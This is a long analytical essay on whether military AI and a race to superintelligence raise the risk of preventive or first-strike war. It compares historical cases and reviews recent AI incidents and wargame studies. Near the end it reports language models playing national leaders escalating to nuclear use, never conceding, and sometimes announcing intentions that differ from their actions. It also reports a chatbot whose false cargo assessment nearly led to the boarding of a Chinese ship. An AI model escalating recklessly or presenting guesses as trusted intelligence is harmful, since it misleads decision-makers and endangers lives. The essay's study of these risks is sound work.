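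A superintelligence might give whoever builds it first a decisive advantage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that defeats cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems, and quotes a comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. But the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state, couldn't destroy Spain's cities in return. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI would bring military advantages, but that these are easy to overstate and that the benefit of getting it first is smaller than it looks.

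The measured lead also leaves little room for the six-month safety delay that Aschenbrenner imagines in Situational Awareness. A country seven months ahead would have a one-month lead after the delay, and a country four months ahead would lose its lead before finishing the safety work.

### Is it an arms race at all?

Some people doubt that states are in an AI arms race. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, makes this case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Political scientists generally use "arms race" for a contest in which rivals increase their military spending or forces unusually fast in response to each other. Military AI didn't fit this definition when Scharre wrote, because it accounted for roughly 1% or less of American defence spending, too little to drive the growth of whole military budgets. AI is also a general-purpose technology that armies use for maintenance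 and paperwork as well as fighting, so buying more of it doesn't always mean buying more weapons.

Hegseth's drive to put AI throughout the armed forces has probably raised that share since. But even if it had tripled, to 3%, military AI would still be a small part of the budget, and Scharre could reasonably say the name doesn't fit. He does worry about the competition, particularly that each side will rush its systems into use before testing them properly.

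Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but he worries about the effects of describing AI development as a race. He and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could start a race even if nobody was racing at the time. If American officials say that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese officials have to consider what the United States would do to China after winning. A speech meant to raise money for American laboratories may therefore help Chinese laboratories get funding too.

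Both arguments are good reasons to avoid the phrase, but neither shows that the first mover would gain little. Spending is a poor measure of that gain. The Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb for less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. Private companies also pay for most frontier AI, so defence budgets leave out most of the competition.

China's nuclear expansion fits Scharre's definition of an arms race better than military AI does. China is adding warheads quickly, partly in response to America's ability to find and destroy them. If fear of AI leads China to build still more, AI will have worsened a nuclear arms race even though it takes up only a small part of either side's budget.

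### What would settle the question

The best test for nuclear forces would be for a navy to use AI to hunt its own submarines. If AI could follow nearly all of them for weeks without help from their commanders, Fearon would have to rely much more on his other countermeasures. The navy would keep the result secret, but its government might give it away by keeping bombers in the air or moving submarines to protected waters. China's decision to build a new class of missile submarine suggests that it still expects these submarines to be able to hide. The test for mobile launchers is whether an attacker can continuously track one whose crew uses decoys and chooses routes at random.

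In cyber conflict, researchers could measure how often separate teams using AI find the same software flaw, and how long the owners of affected systems then take to fix it. If the rediscovery rate stayed near 5% over three years, attackers could keep hoarding flaws. If it rose above 50% within a year while power grids and hospitals still took months to install fixes, attackers would have a strong reason to use the flaws they had. Faster fixes at power grids and hospitals would reduce the damage attackers could do.

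The current size of the lead in frontier AI matters less than how it changes once AI does more of the research. A lead of a few months could become overwhelming if the leader began to gain 30 or 40 points a year while its rivals still gained 14, but not if the rivals sped up at nearly the same time. War games could test the military value of a lead directly by giving two equal forces models released seven months apart and recording how often the side with the newer model won.

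## How states have acted when a new weapon offered an advantage

Even a large advantage matters only if leaders act on it, and the history of earlier weapons gives some evidence about when they do. If deterrence works as its supporters expect, governments should have used new weapons against rivals that couldn't retaliate and held back against rivals that could. The history of poison gas fits that prediction fairly well, but July 1914 and the years when only the United States had the atomic bomb do not.

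### July 1914

In July 1914, the advantage came more from mobilising early than from any single weapon. Most soldiers in the continental armies were reservists, who had to leave their jobs, collect their rifles and travel to the frontier by train. A country that mobilised a few days before its enemy would briefly have more men in place. The enemy could still retaliate, since every great power had millions of soldiers and at least one ally.

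Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that this small head start looked decisive because Europeans wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders are in a trench.

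A head start is worth having only if a state can prepare in secret for a while, its preparations shift the balance of forces, and that shift lets it take or hold more territory. Van Evera finds that many leaders in 1914 believed all three conditions held. The French commander Joseph Joffre told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, warned the Austrians on 30 July that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

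The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Germany would quietly call up its reservists by personal letter. He apparently also thought that Russia could mobilise without Germany noticing, but on the morning of the Russian mobilisation the German ambassador arrived at Sazonov's ministry holding one of the red posters that announced it.

Russia had begun preliminary measures on 25 and 26 July 1914 and ordered full mobilisation on the 30th. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so it couldn't let the Russians prepare for long. Its plan also required troops to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège before the Belgians could organise a defence. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium three days later.

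Van Evera admits that nobody can know the leaders' motives for certain. He also quotes evidence against his argument. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects this whole account. Using newly available evidence, he argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, not out of fear that their enemies would move first, and that they expected it to be long and bloody. If he is right, the standard example of the security dilemma is a case of aggression, and better communication between the capitals would not have prevented the war.

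*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) supports part of this. In it, the historian Marc Trachtenberg notes that Moltke predicted as early as 1905 that a war with France alone would exhaust Germany even if it won. But he also finds that the German generals pressed for action in late July 1914 mainly because they were learning about Russia's secret preparations, which were ruining their own plan. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who was chancellor in 1914, later said that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". The army had told him that Germany could fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later.

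Trachtenberg sees the same thinking in Paris, where a senior general wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better occasion for war. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that the resemblance is misleading, since Germany wanted war before Russia became too strong, while France and Russia prepared because they correctly believed that Germany was about to start one.

The evidence seems to support the preventive motive for Germany's decision better than the preemptive one. Fear of mobilising second probably explains why the last week went so quickly. A slower timetable would have given the diplomats more days, but the continental governments might have wasted the extra time. Trachtenberg finds that they gave remarkably little thought to what a settlement might contain.

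In July 1914, Moltke expected terrible losses but still recommended war, because he thought Germany would have to fight eventually and would do worse later. This is an awkward case for deterrence, which depends on leaders comparing war with peace. The threat of retaliation does little to restrain a leader who is comparing war now with war later, because he expects retaliation in both cases.

### Poison gas

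By the spring of 1915, the war on the Western Front had stalled in the trenches, and Germany had by far the largest chemical industry of any country fighting. Chlorine gas is heavier than air, so it sinks into trenches and reaches soldiers sheltered from bullets.

Germany had made a promise that nearly ruled out such a weapon. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899), signed at The Hague, governments agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating gases. Britain joined in August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907). The promise applied only in a war between members, and it lapsed if a non-member entered the fighting.

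The Hague ban on gas covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread it, which left loopholes. In October 1914 German guns fired shells that released an irritant but also scattered shrapnel, so that spreading gas was not their only purpose. At Ypres, on 22 April 1915, German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine from cylinders, which are not projectiles. But a separate Hague rule banned poisoned weapons in general, so this was a weak defence. The Germans also pointed out that French soldiers had already used tear-gas grenades.

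Some German commanders foresaw retaliation. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria wrote in his diary that if gas worked, the enemy would copy it and could use it far more often, because the wind in Flanders usually blew towards the German lines. Berthold von Deimling, whose corps carried out the attack, later recalled that the job had disgusted him and compared it to poisoning rats. He went ahead because he hoped taking Ypres might help decide the war.

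The gas opened a gap of about four miles in the French line. But the German high command had treated the attack as a trial and kept few reserves behind it, so its troops advanced a short way and dug in. The Allies had crude masks within days. On 25 September, five months after Ypres, Britain released about 140 tonnes of its own chlorine at Loos, and in places the wind carried it back over British soldiers.

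Both sides then used gas until the war ended. It killed perhaps 90,000 people, about 1% of the soldiers who died, and did not decide any campaign. Germany had gained five months in which its enemies couldn't retaliate with gas, but it had wasted the surprise by using the weapon before its army was ready to take advantage.

In the Second World War both sides had much deadlier gases, but neither Germany nor its main European enemies used them on the battlefield, apart from a few small or disputed incidents. Leaders openly threatened to retaliate. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, British bombers would use it against military targets across Germany. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first but would answer any gas attack in kind.

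Besides fear of retaliation, Germany had practical reasons not to use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Gas suits trench warfare better than fast armoured advances, where an army may have to cross the ground it has just poisoned. Germany also relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, which are hard to protect from gas. Moral objections can't have been the reason, since the same government murdered millions of people, many of them in gas chambers.

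How the same states treated weaker opponents is stronger evidence for deterrence. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. Japan used gas many times against Chinese troops, who had almost none, but hardly ever against American troops, after Roosevelt had publicly threatened retaliation. Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish villages in the 1980s, but not against the American-led coalition in 1991. In the Japanese and Iraqi cases, the same government had the same weapon, and the main difference was the opponent's ability to retaliate.

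This deterrence was weaker than it looks. By 1943 Germany was producing tabun, a nerve agent that can kill through the skin, and the Allies had nothing like it. Hitler might have gained an advantage by using it first. But the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, and this mistaken advice helped deter him from using tabun.

A state that feared conquest could still consider using a weapon first, despite the prospect of retaliation. In 1940 British planners intended to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches, which would have made Britain the first to use it. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a large gas attack on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate and partly because they doubted that gas would be decisive.

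### The atomic bomb

Fear of a German bomb started the American programme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

The same fear led the Allies to make the first attacks on a nuclear programme. The Norsk Hydro hydroelectric plant in occupied Norway produced heavy water, which German researchers wanted for a reactor. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water out of Norway in 1944.

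German officials had decided in 1942 that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war. American investigators learned how little progress Germany had made when they found a physicist's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory soon afterwards because he no longer saw a reason to build the bomb, but almost nobody else left. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later said that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered.

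By then the target was Japan, which had no prospect of building a bomb before the war ended. In June 1945, a committee under the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, recommended that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, feared that a surprise attack would start an arms race, and proposed showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place first. Oppenheimer and three other physicists who advised Stimson answered that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

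The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. President Truman said on 9 August, "Having found the bomb we have used it," and explained that he wanted to shorten the war and save American lives. Historians still argue about how much other motives mattered, such as impressing the Soviet Union and justifying a project that had cost $2 billion.

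The four steps of the argument explain why the United States built the atomic bomb but not why it used it. American leaders did not fear that Japan would use one first. They had a new weapon in the middle of a terrible war. Japan had no atomic bomb to retaliate with, which made the decision easier, although the surviving papers don't show anyone considering what Truman would have done if it had.

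The Manhattan Project continued even after its leaders learned that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. By late 1944, the project had factories, a huge workforce and another enemy, Japan, to use the bomb against. American companies also have their own reasons to keep working towards superintelligence, so proof that China isn't racing to build it might not stop them.

### The American monopoly

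From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. American officials expected the Soviet Union to get them eventually and to become far more dangerous when it did. This resembles the situation in Fearon's model of preventive war.

Some Americans concluded that the United States should be willing to start a preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the administration quickly disowned the idea. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman told the country, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war."

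The military case for such a war was weaker than the American monopoly on atomic bombs suggests. The United States had only about 50 of them in 1948. In May 1949 a committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop roughly 130 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths, but did not think the attack would make the Soviet Union surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

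The Soviet Union could retaliate to an American attack by invading countries that the United States wanted to protect, although it could not strike American cities. NSC 68, a secret 1950 review of American strategy, accepted this. It estimated that the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States serious damage. It still rejected a preventive war, arguing that an attack would probably fail to bring surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

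Eisenhower returned to the question of preventive war in 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing hydrogen bombs. In a memo to his Secretary of State, he wondered whether the cost of an endless arms race might oblige the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". In 1954, planners working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the government consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union caught up. The head of the Army objected, and Eisenhower told reporters that preventive war was now an impossibility. The government formally ruled it out in a policy statement at the end of the year.

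The United States fought the Korean War from 1950 to 1953 without using atomic weapons, although it had used them against Japan in 1945. Neither North Korea nor China had any, but their Soviet ally had a few. Fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union was one reason for the restraint, and the shock of Hiroshima may have been another.

In the early 1960s American officials again considered a preventive attack, this time on China. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, his options included striking the nuclear sites with tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963 an American envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

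American officials continued to consider attacking China's nuclear sites after Kennedy's death. In 1964 a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. It also noted that China could rebuild, and that American intelligence might have missed some of the sites. In September Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

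When the United States held back from attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, China could not have hit it with a nuclear weapon. China could have sent troops into neighbouring countries, though, and Fuhrmann counts the military consequences among the reasons for American restraint. The attack also looked likely to delay the programme by only a few years, which made it a poor option even without the risk of retaliation. That risk is therefore unlikely to explain all of the restraint.

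During the border crisis of 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites but decided against it. China already had a few bombs, which must have made an attack look riskier but didn't stop the Soviets from considering one.

### Bombing a rival's nuclear programme

Israel was less cautious. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before the Iraqis had started it up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if Israel had done nothing, Saddam Hussein would have built three, four or five bombs, and "this country and this people would have been lost". Iraq could do little in return because its air force was busy fighting Iran.

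Osirak was a civilian reactor under international inspection, and experts still dispute whether it could have given Iraq a bomb. After Israel destroyed it in 1981, Iraq moved its work into secret uranium enrichment plants and committed far more people and money to it. American bombers missed some of these plants during the 1991 Gulf War because the US government didn't know they existed. The Israeli attack may have delayed an Iraqi bomb and also made Iraq more determined to build one.

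The Israeli attack on a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007 went better. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not rebuild, and few governments complained. Iraq and Syria had each relied on one vital site, but Fuhrmann warned more than a decade before the attacks of 2025 that Iran had at least six important ones. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each site would have only a 53% chance of destroying all six, and any site it didn't know about would survive.

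In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear and military targets across Iran, and nine days later the United States joined in, dropping very heavy bombs on the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran retaliated by firing hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, killing around 30 people, and a smaller number of missiles at an American air base in Qatar. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites, but an early American intelligence assessment suggested they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months.

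The uranium mattered more than the centrifuges. Just before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further and small enough to move by lorry. Inspectors lost access to it during the war and could not confirm afterwards where it was. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. According to a paper published later that year by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the two countries' efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up the programme through negotiation had not yet succeeded.

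These attacks are the closest precedent for bombing data centres to stop a rival's AI, and their results support Abecassis's doubt that sabotage does more than delay. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Which programmes states attack

Because single cases can mislead, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They used a statistical model to identify what made such episodes more likely when the target had no nuclear weapons.

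States were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the country with the programme had a highly autocratic government, or if their foreign policies diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps take these as signs that the attacker felt severely threatened. Israel, for example, never bombed Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was unfriendly, because the two countries had not fought a major war.

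The result for violent conflict has been checked most thoroughly. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated an effect of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is almost three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9, a modest influence, to 4.8, an overwhelming one. Other researchers got the same numbers from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but not a mistake in deciding which episodes to count.

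Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation appeared to deter attacks. But the targets could retaliate only with conventional forces, so the finding about retaliation has little bearing on how a government would behave towards a nuclear power in an AI race.

It also fits some of the cases poorly. India approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared condemnation. George W. Bush declined to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". In 1994 American officials were ready to risk a war over North Korea's programme, but the likely toll helped persuade them to negotiate. Because the data set includes states that seriously considered an attack and then drew back, a model that groups them with actual attackers can help explain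 why governments were tempted to attack, but not why some decided against it.

There are fewer independent cases than attacks. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on countries without nuclear weapons since 1941, but up to 2000 every nuclear programme attacked belonged to Germany, Iraq or Iran. All three countries had autocratic governments and were at war at some point, so it is difficult to say which of those facts mattered.

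### Does retaliation separate use from restraint?

The table puts the episodes together with the rival's ability to reply.

| Episode | Could the rival reply? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, July 1914 | Yes, at once | Went to war |
| Germany at Ypres, 1915 | Not with gas, for five months | Used gas |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Used gas |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Hardly at all | Used gas |
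| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Kept gas off the battlefield |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | No | Used atomic bombs |
| United States against the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Only by invading Western Europe | Held back |
| United States in Korea, 1950–53 | No, though the Soviet Union had a few bombs | Kept atomic bombs in reserve |
| United States against China, 1963–64 | Only with conventional forces | Held back |
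| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | Hardly at all | Bombed the reactor |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025–26 | With missiles, but not nuclear ones | Bombed nuclear sites |

No government in these cases used a new weapon against a rival that it expected to respond promptly with the same weapon. Germany in 1914 relied on a head start rather than a new weapon, and its leaders thought war was coming anyway. A rival's weakness is a much poorer predictor of whether a state will use a new weapon, because the United States three times held back from using its bombs against states that couldn't match them.

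Counting other kinds of retaliation helps explain those three. The Soviet army in Europe protected the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and Chinese troops may have done the same for China. But almost every country can hurt an attacker somehow, and Iran was attacked despite its missiles. If any possible retaliation can explain why an attack didn't happen, no case could contradict the theory.

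The attacks at Ypres and Hiroshima and in Ethiopia and China all came during wars that were already under way, while most of the restraint came in peacetime. Perhaps states use a new weapon when they are already fighting and hold back when they aren't, whatever the rival could do. The absence of battlefield gas in the Second World War is evidence against this. Germany and Britain were bombing each other's cities, but each held back gas, which the other could have used in reply.

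Fear that a rival would move first mattered less than the four-step argument suggests. It hastened the mobilisations of 1914, and fear of a future bomb motivated the Manhattan Project and the raid on Osirak. But the Germans used gas at Ypres, the Italians used it in Ethiopia, and the Americans dropped atomic bombs on Japan because they thought it would help them win a war. They didn't need to believe that the enemy was about to use the same weapon.

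Proportions from so few cases are weak evidence, especially since the cases influenced one another. The generals of 1939 remembered the gas attacks at Ypres, and Iran had dispersed and buried its nuclear plants partly because Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

The table probably also leaves out many cases in which states held back. In nine of its cases the rival had no comparable means of reply, and the stronger side attacked in six of them. If historians have missed nine more occasions on which a government decided against using such an advantage, the share that ended in attack falls from two-thirds to one-third. They may well have missed some, because a decision not to attack is harder to detect than an attack and may never be written down. Even when there are documents, they can stay secret for decades, as the American ones on attacking China's programme did.

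## Does military AI make first use more likely in a crisis?

In July 1914, Europe's governments had several weeks to decide whether to fight. A government warned of a nuclear attack may have 15 minutes, and military AI could shorten that time. AI could also produce a false warning, or lead a government to automate its response because it thinks its rival already has. Any of these could start a war that neither side wanted.

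### Less time to decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the usual time for verifying a nuclear attack and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, may cut this to less than ten minutes. They use AI-enabled controls to steer around radars, so the defender detects them later, even though they aren't much faster than ordinary long-range missiles.

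That estimate probably fits best where a state depends on ground radar. American satellites can detect the heat of a launch whatever the missile does afterwards. But they can't show where a missile that can steer in flight will land, so a president might learn of the attack early and still not know its target.

Leaders need time to check whether a warning is real. Suppose 5% of warnings in a crisis are real, and each independent check, such as a second radar, confirms 95% of real attacks but also wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. One confirmation raises the chance that the attack is real to 33%, two raise it to 83%, and three raise it to 98%. If each check takes five minutes, a leader with 15 minutes can make all three, but a leader with five minutes has to decide after one, when the warning is still probably false.

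A leader who doubts that his forces would survive an attack may launch without waiting for one, as in the earlier discussion of firing on warning. If his rival expects this, the rival has a reason to strike first too, which is the reciprocal fear Schelling described.

Hurried leaders may also choose badly. AI Frontiers points out that they tend to fix on the first ideas proposed. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous plans came up in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

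AI could recover some of this time by speeding up the checks. If each took one minute instead of five, the leader with five minutes could make all three. This helps only if commanders use the saved time for checking, but armies often want AI so that they can act sooner.

### Errors that look like an attack

An AI system could start a crisis without controlling a weapon. It might mistake a rival's military exercise for preparations to attack. The government using the system then puts its forces on alert, and the rival, unaware of the mistake, responds by doing the same. That response seems to confirm the original warning.

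Warning systems made such mistakes long before modern AI. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

People can also misread a machine that is working properly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but a crew under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. More accurate software might not have saved the airliner, because the crew already expected an attack. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, instead blames Aegis for misidentifying the airliner as a fighter.

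### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a more recent case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it across the military.

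American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

The whole account rests on four unnamed sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that all four told CNN about the move to intercept, but only two described the boarding party and only two described the aircraft. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one person. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not comment. Ynetnews places the incident "last spring", which some readers could take to mean 2025, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) confirms that it happened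 in 2026.

War was probably not the most likely result. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found no such chemicals. The Chinese government was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding at sea in the middle of a war would have been much more dangerous than an agreed inspection. Still, the Yinhe case shows that American intelligence could make this kind of mistake without using a chatbot.

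In the 2026 case, American officials apparently thought they were stopping a shipment, and nothing in the account suggests that they feared a Chinese attack or wanted to strike China first. The case is an example of error under pressure for speed. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that the government has no single set of rules for using it. They were describing the intelligence agencies in general, so this pressure is a likely background to the analyst's mistake but not a proven cause.

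Rivalry still played an indirect part. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, officials justify the rapid adoption of AI partly by saying that the United States must not fall behind an adversary such as China. Pete Hegseth's January strategy applied the same reasoning to the whole department. Such rapid adoption is first use in the sense of early deployment, and in this case it nearly led to a confrontation with the rival that had prompted it.

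AI that speeds up analysis can let more errors through even if it is no less accurate than the people it helps. Suppose analysts write 1,000 urgent reports a year, ten contain a serious mistake, and reviewers catch nine of those. If AI triples the output at the same error rate, 30 reports will contain a serious mistake. If the overworked reviewers now catch only 70% of them, nine get through instead of one.

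The analyst's second use of AI, putting the claim into the standard format, may have mattered as much as the first. It made a chatbot's guess look like a report that officers are used to trusting, though it added no evidence.

### Handing decisions to machines

A state might also automate its decisions because it thinks its rival has. Suppose the United States automates part of its missile defence so that it can respond within seconds. Chinese planners can't see how much of the process is automatic, because the software is secret. They assume the worst, conclude that their own officers are too slow, and automate too. The Americans are just as unsure about China, so they automate more. A mistake by one side's system could then set off the other's before anyone had time to intervene.

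In the opening game, a state held back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. A false rumour that the rival had automated could therefore lead the state to automate too, even if both governments preferred to keep people in charge.

Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible, because it leaves less to human control and so gives leaders less chance to back down.

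The pressure to automate a military decision depends largely on how quickly it must be made. A warship may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and many ships already carry guns that can fire automatically. Nuclear retaliation doesn't need that speed as long as some nuclear-armed submarines would survive an attack. So rivals are most likely to push each other into automating missile defence, drone warfare and cyber defence. Automation in these areas could still affect nuclear forces, for instance if an automated cyber defence disabled a network that also carried nuclear warnings.

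The war with Iran shows how fast conventional fighting has become. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find and destroy them. One military analysis called the result a "90-second war".

Wars like this one could draw in larger powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model this risk as the product of four factors: how often smaller wars happen, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to de-escalate fail. They expect AI to make de-escalation fail more often by leaving less time for diplomacy, although they think AI tools for managing crises could partly offset this. They don't estimate the size of the effect, but as a hypothetical example,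 if the failure rate rose from 2% to 4%, the risk of a great-power war would double even if crises became no more frequent.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tried to find out how AI would behave in a crisis by asking language models to play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, which put models in charge of invented countries. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use.

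Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could differ from their action. Occasionally, a random "accident" replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

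At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that destroys cities. This table shows how far each model went and how often it beat the other two:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
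|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 14% for GPT-5.2 is misleading because both times it reached all-out war, an accident pushed it there from a lower step that it had chosen. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war. Accidents happened in 86% of the games but led to all-out war only when a model had already escalated close to that level. The same may be true of real forces, since a mistake is more dangerous when they are already on high alert.

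GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In the games with a deadline, the models were told that whoever was behind on a certain turn would lose for good. Their situation was closer to that of Fearon's declining state, which fights before its chance disappears. The deadline didn't make the models think any faster, so the result doesn't show that having less time to decide makes leaders aggressive. Payne also used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so he can't be sure that the deadline caused the change.

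In one scenario that tested the fear of a first strike, two models made opposite choices. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. When Claude faced Gemini in the same scenario, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and stepped back.

Threats rarely worked. After one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other reduced its aggression 25% of the time. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly.

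Payne's game had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done the same. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that models can be more aggressive. Both say the models' choices changed with how the researchers described the scenario.

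### Why another test found far less nuclear use

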